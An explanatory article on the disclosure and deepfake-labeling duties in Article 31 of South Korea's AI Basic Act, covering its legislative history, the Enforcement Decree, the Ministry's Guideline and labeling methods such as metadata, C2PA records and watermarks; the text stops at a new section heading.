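# Generative AI disclosure and deepfake labeling rules in South Korea's AI Basic Act

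## The AI Basic Act and the terms its labeling rules use

South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the country's AI industry and places duties on companies that supply AI. The National Assembly passed it on December 26, 2024, merging 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government promulgated it on January 21, 2025, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Some English sources call the same law the AI Framework Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses "framework act" in its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), because that is the official Korean convention, though the translator notes that "basic act" is more literal.

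Most of the AI Basic Act is unrelated to labeling. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists six chapters, two of which cover matters such as government AI bodies, training data, start-ups and data centers. The duties on companies are mainly in the fourth chapter, which includes Article 31, "Obligation to ensure AI transparency". The Ministry of Science and ICT (the Ministry) writes and enforces the detailed rules.

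Article 31 contains three duties:

1. A company that offers a product or service using generative AI, or using AI in certain sensitive fields, must tell its users so in advance.
2. A company that provides generative AI must indicate that the output came from generative AI.
3. A company that uses AI to provide sound, images or video that are hard to tell from the real thing must make that origin clear to users, though it may do so discreetly where the output is a work of art.

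Advance notice therefore concerns a service, while a label concerns a particular piece of content.

### In what sense the law came first

The European Union adopted its AI Act before Korea did, in 2024, so Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, ranks Korea second. The Chosun Daily's headline on the day the Korean Act took effect, "World's First Comprehensive AI Legal Framework", therefore holds only with some qualifiers. Korea brought in its main duties together, while the EU phased its law in. The EU's bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, both before the Korean Act took effect. Most of the remaining EU rules were due in August 2026, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products were due in August 2027. An amendment has since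 moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

The more careful descriptions of the Act include qualifiers. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University and a persistent critic of the Act, calls it "the world's earliest fully implemented horizontal AI law" in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). He uses "horizontal" for rules that apply across all sectors rather than to one. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, calls it the first national framework, coming after the EU's supranational one. "National" is the weaker qualifier because Park also counts Italy among the horizontal regimes, and Italy's own AI law took effect in October 2025. "Fully implemented" also needs a caveat, because the Ministry is generally deferring investigations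 and fines for at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a summary for American exporters.

China's nationwide measures on labeling synthetic content took effect on September 1, 2025, before Korea's labeling duties. Korea did move before the EU, where the Commission approved the content of its draft *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on July 20, 2026, six months after the Korean duties began.

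### Three layers of rules

A company has to read three texts to know what the rules require. The Act ranks highest, and only the legislature can change it. The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree, ranks below the Act and fills in what it leaves open. Article 31(4) of the Act expressly delegates the methods of notice and labeling, and the exceptions to them, to the Decree, which covers them in its Article 23. The Ministry's Transparency Guideline ranks lowest and is a handbook of examples by type of service and type of file.

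The Act is legally binding, and so is the Decree, which draws its force from the Act, but the Guideline is not. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes both the Decree and the Ministry's guidelines as interpretive rather than legally binding, which is correct only for the guidelines. Park makes the narrower point that the Ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts.

Most practical answers come from the Guideline because the two binding texts are so short. If a customer downloads a picture from an image generator, the Act requires only an indication that generative AI made it. The Decree lets the company use either a label that people can perceive or one that machines can read, but a company that chooses the machine-readable kind must also give a text or spoken notice at least once. Neither text specifies where the notice goes, but the Guideline does. According to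 a summary by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, a logo in the picture is enough, and so is hidden data in the file if the customer sees or hears a notice at the time of download. While the picture stays inside the service, an on-screen notice is enough.

The Ministry wrote the Guideline because companies had told it that the Act and Decree were hard to apply on their own, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*. The Guideline mattered more because the final Decree came so late. The government promulgated the Decree on January 21, 2026, one day before it took effect, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The Ministry released a revised Guideline on January 27, five days after the duties took effect, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*.

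The Guideline gives companies good evidence of how the Ministry, which conducts investigations, will act. It offers weaker protection in court, where a judge could interpret the Act differently. The Ministry can also revise the Guideline without the legislature's approval, and has said it will keep refining it.

### What counts as generative AI and as a deepfake

The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces text, sound, images, video and other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. This includes a chatbot that drafts a complaint letter, but not a spam filter.

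High-impact AI is a system that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in an area the Act lists, such as hiring, loan decisions, medical devices or drinking water. The transparency rules require a company to give advance notice of such a system even when it generates no content, as with software that scores loan applicants.

Article 31(3) covers "virtual" sound, images or video that are difficult to distinguish from real ones, which the Korean guidance calls deepfake outputs. This meaning is wider than the ordinary one, which suggests a swapped face and an intent to deceive. The article does not mention deception, so a furniture shop's photorealistic picture of a living room that does not exist can be a deepfake output, even though it shows nobody and harms nobody. An obvious cartoon of the same room is not a deepfake output. Text is also excluded,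 however convincing it is, because the paragraph lists only sound, images and video.

### Operators, users and affected persons

The Article 31 duties fall on AI business operators ("operators"). The Act recognizes two types. The first develops and provides AI. Shin & Kim give the examples of Naver, the Korean internet company behind the HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI with ChatGPT. The second offers a product or service built on AI that someone else developed, as the Korean company Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service. Translations call the second type an "AI-using business operator", "AI utilization business operator" or "AI deployer". The last term can mislead readers who know the EU's law. The law firm Cooley warns that the Korean types do not correspond to the EU's "provider" and "deployer".

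A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service, not only consumers. A YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user. According to the Ministry, so is a film studio that buys a service to make its actors look younger. The Act does not require either of them to label anything, even though both publish to large audiences.

What decides the matter is the activity, so one company can hold both roles. A game studio that draws its background art with an AI tool is a user of that tool. If it also puts an AI character into the game for players to talk to, it is providing an AI service, and for that it is an operator. (Where exactly the line falls is in dispute.)

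The third group is affected persons. The English summary by the law school at NYCU, a university in Taiwan, translates the definition as people whose life, physical safety and fundamental rights an AI product or service significantly affects. Park illustrates the roles with hiring software that one company develops, a second resells, and a third uses to recruit, with a job applicant receiving a score. Under the Ministry's interpretation, the developer and the reseller are operators, the recruiting company is the user, and the applicant is the affected person.

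Park also uses "affected person" for people whom synthetic content might deceive, which is the usual sense in the labeling debate. When a YouTuber posts a Sora video, OpenAI is the operator, the YouTuber is the user, and the viewer is the affected person. Article 31 refers to informing users, but the viewer has the most need to know and learns of the video's origin only if the video still carries a label.

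### How the labels work

The Korean rules distinguish labels that people can perceive from labels that software has to detect. Operators can comply using several techniques, which differ in what data they store and where.

The simplest label is a visible logo. The generator replaces some of the picture's pixels with a mark, such as Google's "Gemini" name and star or the Sora logo in the corner of a video. Anyone who can see the image can read the mark. The equivalent for sound is a spoken notice, a few seconds of speech at the start of a recording saying that AI generated it. Listeners need no equipment to detect the notice, but anyone who joins halfway through will miss it.

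Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound itself. A phone stores the date and camera model of a photograph this way, and an AI tool can use the same kind of field to record that it made the image. For other formats, Shin & Kim mention a document's author information or a comment in computer code. People viewing the picture don't see the entry, but anyone who opens the file's properties can read it without a password or key, and so can a platform's software. Anyone with an editing program can also rewrite or delete ordinary metadata.

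A signed provenance record is metadata with protection against tampering. The best-known design comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Statement 8*, from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency, describes C2PA as developing an open standard for establishing the origin and edits of digital content. The generator first lists facts such as which tool made the picture, when, and what edits followed. It then computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that changes if even one pixel does. Finally, it signs the list and the hash with a private key that only the signer holds. The record is usually stored inside the file, but it can also be stored on a server.

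Anyone with software that supports the standard can check such a record. The software recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and uses the signer's public certificate to confirm who signed. If someone has retouched the picture without adding a new signed entry, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. A successful check confirms who signed the record and that nobody has altered the content since, but not that what the picture shows is true. A missing record does not prove that a human made the picture, since many tools never write one and anyone can remove one.

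An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. The generator changes the pixels or the sound wave too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can find. The pattern may show only that the content came from the developer's model, or it may hold a short code, such as one that points to a provenance record on a server. Because the pattern spreads through the whole image or recording, it does not depend on the file's metadata. But fewer people can read it, because a detector usually needs the developer's secret key or software. The developer therefore decides who gets to check. Detection is also statistical, so a positive result means the pattern is very likely, but not certainly, present.

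In one common design for watermarking text, a secret key marks about half of the vocabulary as favored at each step, and the model chooses favored words more often. Someone writing without the key will use favored words about half the time, which in a 200-word passage is 100, give or take about 7. A count of 140 exceeds that average by more than five times the normal spread, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages. In a 20-word passage, the same proportion is 14 favored words, and about one ordinary passage in seventeen would reach that by chance. Short texts therefore hold too little evidence, and paraphrasing a long text replaces the words that provided it.

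The software industry's trade group BSA says various tools already let consumers check whether AI made an image or audiovisual content. But it considers mandatory labels on AI-generated text hard to put into practice, and recommends that governments focus on ensuring people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

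## How the labeling duty was written, up to January 2026

### Where the idea came from

The South Korean government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and lawmakers introduced the first bill in July 2020, before most people had used generative AI. Lawmakers proposed eleven bills in the National Assembly that sat from 2020 to 2024, and a subcommittee approved a merged version in February 2023. That version lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. Park attributes the failure largely to a clause declaring that the state should allow AI products first and regulate them later. Civil society groups opposed the clause, and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it.

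The next Assembly opened in 2024, and by the end of October it had eleven AI bills pending. Six would have required companies to disclose their use of generative AI and label its output. The count comes from a table in *Civil Society Opinion on the Artificial Intelligence Bills* (2024), a Korean-language submission by the lawyers' group Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy.

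Sexual deepfakes gave the duty a public justification. In 2024, Korean users of the messaging app Telegram made sexually explicit content with AI, mostly of underage girls, as Lee recounts. On August 28, Kim Nam-chul, a director general at the Ministry, said at a public forum that the Ministry was preparing to add a watermark rule against deepfakes and fake news to the AI Basic Act. He also admitted that the authorities would struggle to act against Telegram because it has no servers in Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*.

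The idea of labeling predated Kim's announcement. One of the six bills came from Jeong Jeom-sik of the conservative People Power Party, and the four civil society groups had already published comments on it by July 1. A label was also a weak remedy for this kind of abuse, because marking a sexual image as AI-made does little for the girl it shows, and people who make such images can choose a tool that adds no mark. The Assembly dealt with the abuse through criminal law. Lee notes that a 2024 law made it a crime to view sexually explicit deepfakes. Lee also notes that an amendment to the election law banned election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote.

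### What each side wanted

The Ministry mainly wanted a law soon. In May 2024 the minister at the time warned that the opportunity would be lost if the bill did not pass that month. Park argues that the Ministry combined industry support and regulation in one bill so that supporters of each would get something. He reports that Ministry officials informally implied that promoting industry was the main aim and that they needed the regulatory parts to win over civil society groups and progressive lawmakers. Park is not a neutral source, since he advised the Ministry against copying the EU in 2021 and later helped draft proposals to amend the Act. But his account fits the Ministry's public insistence on speed.

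Lawmakers on the Assembly's science and ICT committee, which oversees the Ministry, hoped to be among the first in the world to pass an AI law. The committee also handles broadcasting, a fiercely partisan subject in Korea. Eleven of its twenty members were former journalists, and only three had a background in science or technology. Park attributes the overlap between the Act's two labeling paragraphs to the committee's uneven expertise.

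Korean platforms such as Naver and Kakao welcomed the support for industry but worried about the rules. In early December 2024, the news site MyDaily reported that companies were complaining about the technical limits of watermarks and the risk of duplicate regulation. BSA had already asked the government in 2021 to define users and operators more clearly.

The civil society groups made the same complaint for a different reason. They wanted an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI and gave rights to people affected by AI systems. Most of the bills defined a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, and the groups asked who that would be when a hospital uses AI to diagnose a patient. The hospital receives the product but uses it to serve the patient, who may never touch it. Only Kim Woo-young's bill clearly separated companies that supply AI from organizations that use it in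 their own work. The groups endorsed that distinction, but the bill contained no labeling duty. The Act that passed has a labeling duty, but it also has the kind of definition of a user that the groups had criticized.

The groups did not object to labels themselves, but they thought the bills were too narrow because general-purpose models that write text can also make predictions and decisions. They wanted developers of such models to meet safety duties and publish an outline of their training data. The National Human Rights Commission instead prioritized a human rights impact assessment, which it had recommended in 2023.

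### Passage in December 2024

On November 26, 2024, the science and ICT committee unanimously approved a merged bill, according to *South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (2024), by Choonsik Yoo of the news service MLex. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly Passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists the 19 bills that went into it: five from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides.

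The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which reviews bills before the final vote, took up the text on December 17. Jeong Hyang-mi, a culture ministry official, asked that Article 31(4) also require companies to disclose a list of the data used to train generative AI. Authors and artists could have used the list to check whether a company had trained on their work. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the request unacceptable. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, replied that the acting prime minister had settled the matter that morning and that the official seemed to have bypassed the proper hierarchy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Article 31 therefore still covered disclosing AI and labeling its output, but not training data.

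The committee's chair argued that the Assembly should pass the bill first and fix any gaps by amendment. Minister Yoo gave much the same answer to a lawmaker who objected to the exemption for military AI. Because both were willing to make corrections later, there was little pressure to improve the wording of Article 31.

The full Assembly passed the Act on December 26. Choi describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan, even though President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law three weeks earlier and the Assembly had since impeached him. In its press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) promised to prepare the detailed rules in the first half of 2025. Civil society groups were more critical. In *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed the Act's lack of banned uses, weak penalties and inadequate rights for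 affected people among its main faults, but did not include labeling.

### The text of Article 31

Paragraph (1) requires operators to give advance notice that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, but they do not have to name the model or explain how it works.

For every kind of output, including text, paragraph (2) requires the operator to indicate that generative AI produced it. The paragraph does not specify who should be able to see the indication or how prominent it has to be.

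Paragraph (3), which covers deepfake output, does set a standard by requiring the operator to give notice of the output's origin, or label it, "in a manner that users can clearly recognize". A second sentence lets the operator do this for artistic or creative works in a way that does not hinder people's enjoyment of them.

Under paragraph (4), the Enforcement Decree sets the methods and exceptions, including whether a mark that only software can read counts as a label. The Assembly passed the labeling duty without defining a label, so the Ministry had to do so in 2025.

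### Does Article 31 impose the same duty twice?

Park writes that paragraphs (2) and (3) largely overlap and attributes the redundancy to a drafting error. A realistic video from a generative tool does fall under both paragraphs, and an operator that labels it clearly enough for paragraph (3) has also satisfied paragraph (2). Paragraph (3) refers to an "AI system" instead of generative AI, but this hardly separates the two. In CSET's translation, "AI system" covers any AI-based system that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. A system that only predicts or recommends does not produce video, and one that produces convincing video will almost always meet the Act's definition of generative AI.

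Paragraphs (2) and (3) overlap, but each adds a requirement. Without paragraph (2), operators would not have to label a chatbot's essay or an obvious cartoon. Without paragraph (3), they would still have to label a fake news clip, but nothing in the Act would require the label to be clear. The final Enforcement Decree applies this difference by accepting machine-readable labels for ordinary output but, as Park himself reports, only human-perceivable ones for deepfake output. Shin & Kim also treat the two paragraphs as separate duties. Paragraph (2) is better read as a general rule and paragraph (3) as a stricter one for the most deceptive output, though lawmakers could have written this more neatly as one paragraph with a stricter second sentence.

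Park infers the error from the wording of the Act and cites no draft or committee minutes showing that lawmakers meant to create a single duty. The two paragraphs may instead come from the EU's AI Act, on which he says Korea modeled its law. The EU requires companies that provide AI systems to watermark output, and organizations that deploy those systems to label deepfakes. Korea's Act has only one category, the AI business operator, so both duties fall on the same company. This would explain why Korea has two paragraphs and why they overlap, but it is an inference from the two laws.

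The Act allows discreet labels for art only in paragraph (3), which covers a photorealistic AI film but not an AI cartoon, since the cartoon falls only under paragraph (2). This gap matters less under the Decree, which lets the cartoon's label be machine-readable and therefore invisible.

Park's stronger criticism is that Article 31 directs the notice to users, who normally know that the output is synthetic, rather than to viewers, who might be fooled by it. The four civil society groups had warned in October 2024 that the bills' definition of a user could leave out people affected by AI who don't use it. Their examples were patients, welfare claimants and criminal suspects, but the same problem applies to people who view deepfakes.

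### A year of drafting and calls for delay

The Ministry launched a task force of about 80 experts on January 15, 2025, six days before the Act's promulgation. It assigned the transparency guideline to the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards body.

At a parliamentary hearing on February 25, company representatives raised concerns about the watermark rule and called for a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. By April, companies also wanted to know who was responsible for adding a watermark. They were worried because the Act lets the Ministry investigate after a complaint, and start-ups feared that a single investigation could cripple them. The government responded that it might soften the investigation clause through the Enforcement Decree, which it promised to finalize by the end of June, according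 to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*.

On April 17, Hwang Jeong-a and 13 other lawmakers introduced a bill to delay enforcement for three years, until January 2029. Hwang was one of the few former scientists on the science and ICT committee and had sponsored one of the 19 bills that became the Act. Supporters of a delay argued that other countries were turning away from the EU's model and that the Act's flaws would confuse the market. Hwang's delay bill did not win enough support in the committee. On July 2, the Ministry denied reports that it had decided on a three-year deferral, and on September 1 the National Human Rights Commission objected to postponement.

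The Ministry then compromised by keeping the starting date but announcing a grace period of at least a year, which Lee describes as a response to the calls for delay and to the EU's own postponements. Hwang's bill would have pushed back the duties themselves. Under the grace period, operators were still legally required to label from January 22, 2026, but faced little immediate risk of a fine.

The Ministry missed its June deadline for the rules and released a first draft of the Decree on September 8. Park dates the release of the wider package, including draft guidelines, to September 17. The draft Decree had 34 provisions, including a requirement to mark generative AI output with a watermark or another label. The Ministry also chose to narrow the Act by interpretation instead of asking the Assembly to amend it, mainly by counting businesses that use AI in their own work as users, not operators.

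The most sweeping of the objections that followed came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published that September, recommended that the Assembly remove mandatory disclosure from Article 31. ITIF argued that labels and watermarks are technically fragile, differ from country to country, and create a false sense of security because they do not address specific harms such as disinformation. It proposed voluntary provenance standards such as C2PA, digital and AI literacy education, and separate rules for intellectual property violations, election campaigns and online harassment.

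ITIF's case is only partly convincing. Targeted rules suit specific harms better, and Korea already had some, including its laws on sexual and election deepfakes. But C2PA has the same weakness that ITIF finds in mandatory labels, because anyone can strip a provenance record from a file. A voluntary standard would not make the record harder to remove, and fewer files might carry one. The Ministry could not delete a duty from the Act by decree, but it did grant ITIF's separate request for a grace period before fines.

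The trade groups focused on who would bear the duties. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and internet companies, told the Ministry in October that the Ministry was applying the term for AI businesses too broadly and inconsistently. It asked for a clear distinction between developers, who build and supply AI systems, and deployers, who build them into services for the public. It also wanted "user" to mean only the final recipient of the product. BSA made a similar request about developers and deployers on October 3, and asked the Ministry to exempt minor modifications from the transparency rules. Such an exemption would spare, for example, a company whose software only sharpens a photograph. Park says Seoul considered American technology companies' views carefully because of the alliance with the United States, possible trade friction and Korea's need for their technology.

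Civil society groups wanted broader rules. On September 25 they called for genuine public consultation and for the protection of citizens affected by AI. In December the National Human Rights Commission recommended improving the draft Decree. According to Lee, the Commission warned that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably create gaps and loopholes. Companies and civil society groups thus agreed that the roles were unclear, but the companies wanted to know the limits of their liability, while the groups wanted to be sure that somebody was responsible to the public.

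The Ministry published a revised draft on November 12 and opened the required 40-day comment period. The draft called for clear labels on deepfakes and told operators to take users' age and physical condition into account, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. For example, someone with poor eyesight may be unable to read a small caption, and someone who cannot hear would miss a spoken notice. BSA submitted its comments on the draft Enforcement Decree (2025) on December 22, as the period closed. It repeated its earlier concerns and objected that the draft added new duties.

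In a December survey of 101 AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support organization, 98% said they did not feel ready to comply with the Act. The figure covers the whole Act, so it doesn't show how many found labeling in particular difficult. The final Decree did not yet exist when they answered, so even a well-prepared company could not have known exactly which labels the Ministry would accept.

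### The final Decree and the one-time notice

The Assembly amended the Act twice, in October 2025 and on January 20, 2026, before the government issued the final Decree on January 21. The contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute shows new articles on topics such as research institutes and help with the cost of AI products. The overlap in Article 31 remained, although the presidential council on AI had published a draft plan in December that called for changes to the Act's regulatory provisions.

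As a compromise, the Decree accepted hidden, machine-readable labels on ordinary output if the operator also gave a notice at least once. Without the notice, an operator could have met the labeling duty using only metadata that most people would never open. Requiring a visible mark on every file would have spoiled many harmless pictures and documents.

Park writes that the chair of the science and ICT committee directed the Ministry to add the notice. This claim rests on his account alone. His footnote cites only the Decree, which shows that the rule exists but not who asked for it, and Shin & Kim's summary doesn't explain the rule's origin. Park may well have known, since he was a member of the presidential council and draws partly on his own involvement. Such an instruction is also plausible because the committee oversees the Ministry. But the chair had no formal power to write a presidential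 decree, so the Ministry would have been responding to political pressure, not a binding order.

Park sees no sound reason to require the one-time notice, because people who use a generative AI tool already know they are dealing with AI. The best argument for the notice comes from paragraph (2), which requires operators to "indicate" that AI generated the output. A mark that only software can detect arguably indicates nothing to a person, so adding the notice makes the machine-readable option easier to defend under the Act. The notice does much less for the public, because an operator can give it when the customer downloads a picture, and everyone who receives the picture afterwards gets only the hidden mark.

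## What must be disclosed and labeled since January 22, 2026

Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree follows the order of Article 31. It lists where an operator may give advance notice, the permitted kinds of label for generative AI output, extra conditions for deepfake output, and the exceptions. (This material was in Article 22 of the 2025 draft, so comments from that year, such as CCIA's, cite that number.) According to Shin & Kim's page references, pages 11 to 14 of the Transparency Guideline cover content that stays inside a service, and pages 15 to 19 cover exported output (content that a customer downloads or shares).

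A company that runs an image generator may have to inform a customer before they use the service, while the picture is on the screen, and again when they save it.

### Before use: advance notice

Under the final Decree, the operator may write the advance notice on the product or in a contract, manual or terms of service, show it on a screen, or post it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). These examples show how each method could work:

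- Terms of use: an online writing service adds a clause to the terms that customers accept at sign-up, stating that generative AI drafts the text.
- Contract: a vendor of hiring software states in its sales contract that the product uses high-impact AI to score applicants.
- Screen: a photo app displays "This app uses generative AI" when a customer opens it.
- Packaging: a toy maker prints on the box that generative AI produces the doll's replies.
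- Shop notice: a photo booth that redraws customers' portraits has a sign beside the payment screen.

Under the Guideline, the sign in a shop or other physical location should be where customers will clearly notice it before they use the service.

The Guideline accepts a clause in the terms of use, but only as advance notice. The terms are the easiest place to put the notice and probably the least effective, because few customers read them. The Guideline's methods for labeling output inside a service all involve something the customer sees or hears there, such as a logo or an opening message. An operator that relied only on a clause in its terms would therefore meet the notice duty in Article 31(1) but not the labeling duty in Article 31(2).

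A single message can meet both duties. If a chatbot opens with "Generative AI writes the answers in this chat", the customer learns before typing anything that the service runs on AI and that AI generates the answers. The Guideline lists this kind of opening message as a way to label a conversation.

Operators that add AI to an existing product must also inform current customers before they use the new feature. If a map app adds a chatbot in an update, for example, customers who accepted the terms two years ago have had no notice of it. A message that appears when they first open the chatbot would inform them more reliably than an unannounced change to the terms.

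Shin & Kim advise companies whose services transform a customer's own content, such as a photograph, to work out how a single screen will show both the AI label and the information that privacy law requires when they collect personal data.

### Content shown inside a service

While output stays inside the service, the operator can put the label either on the output or in the interface around it. A customer looking at a picture in an app can also see the app's "AI-generated" banner, so the picture doesn't need its own mark yet. The Guideline gives different labeling methods for different types of service.

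The operator of a chatbot or other conversational service can give a notice at the start of the conversation, keep a logo in the chat window, or state on the screen that an AI model is generating the data in real time. If there is too little room for text, the Guideline allows a tooltip, a short explanation that appears when the user points at or selects part of the screen. Shin & Kim also count AI-run virtual artists who talk with fans as conversational services, so an entertainment company that offers one would have to use one of these methods.

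A tooltip is the riskiest of these choices because users see it only if they point at the right spot, and the Guideline permits it only where space is short. A company with a full-width chat window would struggle to justify one.

Operators of voice assistants must notify users before they start, either aloud or in text on a screen. A physical product, such as a voice-controlled appliance, can carry the notice on its exterior. If the user starts the exchange, for example by saying the assistant's name, the operator does not have to repeat the notice with every answer. This exception covers only services that the user activates, so for a service that telephones customers, it is safer to make an announcement at the start of each call.

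In games and metaverse services (shared virtual worlds), operators can identify an AI character that players interact with in the character's name, as in "Blacksmith (AI)", or in its first lines of dialogue. If a game uses AI-generated voices, the operator has to tell players when they begin playing, for instance at login.

Document-drafting services have the lightest rule. The operator displays a logo in the interface and gives a notice before use, but does not have to label each paragraph or draft. Shin & Kim's English summary joins the logo and the notice with "and", while the Korean version separates them only with a comma, which could also mean that either is enough. Operators can avoid this doubt with little effort by doing both.

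Shin & Kim say the distinction between in-service and exported content applies to both of the Act's labeling paragraphs, so these relaxed methods also apply to realistic output. But Article 31(3) still requires an indication that users can clearly recognize. A fixed caption under a lifelike video in the app would meet that standard far more easily than a tooltip.

### Content that leaves the service

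The rules are stricter when a service lets customers take output elsewhere, such as through a download or share button. The output itself then needs a label, even if the interface has already told the customer that AI made it, because anyone who receives the file later will not have seen that notice.

The Guideline's accepted methods for ordinary exported output, as Shin & Kim summarize them, are as follows:

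| Output | Label that people can perceive | Label that software can read |
|---|---|---|
| Text document | Statement in the document's header | Entry in the file's metadata |
| Code | Statement in the project description or in comments in the code | No separate method listed |
| Image | Logo inside the picture | Invisible digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Invisible digital watermark or metadata |
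| Audio | Short spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark that software can detect afterwards, or metadata |
| Slides | Mark on part of the first slide | Metadata, such as the file's author field |

The operator needs only one of the two kinds of label. For a machine-readable label, the Decree requires only that a machine can read it, so the permitted methods vary widely in how well they resist removal. An author field that reads "AI-generated" counts, and so should a signed C2PA record.

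The listed methods for text cover documents that the service supplies as files, as well as code. They do not cover text that a customer copies from a chat window and pastes into an email. Pasted text carries no header or file metadata. An operator could make its copy button add a line such as "Written with AI" to the copied text, but the listed methods do not include this.

The Guideline groups sharing with downloading, even though some share buttons send a link to a page that the operator controls and can label, instead of a file. An operator that labels only that page is taking a risk that it could avoid by marking the picture itself.

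#### When the one-time notice applies

An operator must give the Decree's "at least once" notice only when it relies on a machine-readable label. The Korean wording appears in *The AI Basic Act's Labeling Duty* (2026), a Korean-language paper by Jeong Ju-yeon of Startup Alliance. The Guideline also requires the operator to give the notice at the time of download.

Jeong reports doubts about whether metadata alone is enough. On the Decree's wording it is not.

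"At least once" could mean once per output or once per customer. The Decree ties the notice to "the output", so once per output is the more natural reading. A message that a customer saw in March would then not cover a different picture she downloads in June. The operator can avoid the problem by showing a line such as "AI made this image" in the download window every time. If the customer saves ten pictures together, one message that clearly refers to all ten should be enough.

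#### Game screenshots

The export rule can be awkward to apply to games. Many have built-in tools for saving screenshots or recording clips, which may combine AI-generated scenery and characters with human artists' work. At a seminar in August 2026, a lawyer from the Seoul firm Hwawoo argued that requiring a label on the whole file would go too far. The lawyer called screenshots and recordings incidental functions that document a player's experience, and said that perfect real-time watermarks on such mixed content were close to technically impossible. Mun (2026), in *Do Game Screenshots Made with AI Need a Watermark Too?*, an article on the news site iNews24, reports that the lawyer advised giving a general notice on the loading screen, in the terms or in the game's information section, and keeping internal logs of how the game uses AI.

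This is one lawyer's opinion, not the Ministry's, and it fits poorly with the Guideline. A clip-sharing button exports content from the service, and under the Guideline an earlier notice in the interface does not replace a label on exported output. The technical objection is also weaker than it sounds, because a game can write one line of metadata in the saved file and display a short message without tracking every AI-made tree in a screenshot. Labeling realistic graphics would be harder, since a hidden label would not be enough.

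The lawyer has a better argument about the law's purpose, because few people would mistake a screenshot with a health bar and a score for a photograph. For AI characters and voices inside the game, a studio that follows the advice should still use the Guideline's specific methods, which do not include a general statement on the loading screen.

### The stricter rule for deepfake output

Under Article 23(3) of the Decree, users must be able to easily check the notice or label for deepfake output by sight, by hearing or with software. The operator must also consider its main users' age and their physical and social circumstances.

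The Guideline rules out hidden labels that a viewer could check with an app, even though the word "software" in the Decree seems to leave room for them. According to the Korean version of Shin & Kim's summary, the machine-readable methods do not apply to exported deepfake output. The Asia Business Daily reported that the Ministry says such content needs a label humans can recognize "without exception", although artistic and creative works may carry it more discreetly.

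An operator could argue in court that the binding Decree permits what the Guideline rules out. But the Act itself requires a manner that users can "clearly recognize", and viewers cannot recognize an invisible label without opening a checking tool. An operator can avoid this argument by using a label that people can see or hear. It can also add an invisible watermark, which may help a platform identify the file later but will not count toward the duty.

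For a realistic image, the straightforward method is a logo inside the picture.

Video has the strictest rule. An ordinary animated clip can carry a notice only at the start, but a deepfake video must show a logo or similar indication throughout. This makes sense because people who start watching late or receive an excerpt from the middle would miss an opening notice.

The English and Korean versions of Shin & Kim's summary differ on what "full duration" means. The English version requires the label throughout the entire playback, while the Korean version requires it only during the part that AI generated. The difference matters to a company whose editing tool inserts AI scenes into real footage. If 15 seconds of a ten-minute documentary are synthetic, the English wording requires a logo for all ten minutes and the Korean for only those 15 seconds. The Korean version is closer to the official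 text and gives viewers more useful information, since a logo over the whole film would wrongly suggest that the real footage was synthetic too.

Audio is easier to label than video because the Guideline asks only for a brief statement at the start and expressly does not require one throughout the recording. Shin & Kim's summary mentions no requirement for a longer label on deepfake audio, so the opening statement appears to be enough, provided that people can hear it. People who start listening partway through a synthetic recording therefore get no warning, unlike those who join a synthetic video late. This is probably because a continuous spoken label would compete with the speech, whereas a small logo can share the screen with a speaker's face.

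The condition about age and ability affects how the operator designs the label. A service for young children could use a familiar symbol or a spoken sentence where an adult service would use the words "AI-generated". The operator could enlarge the logo or add speech for users with poor eyesight, and repeat a spoken notice in text for deaf users. The Decree sets no minimum size, contrast or wording, so the operator has to make these choices and be able to defend them.

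The condition refers to the operator's main users, who may be quite different from the eventual audience. For example, the main users of a video generator for marketing staff are working adults, but they may use it to make videos for retired people. Under the Decree's wording, the operator should design the label for the marketing staff.

### What counts as hard to tell from reality

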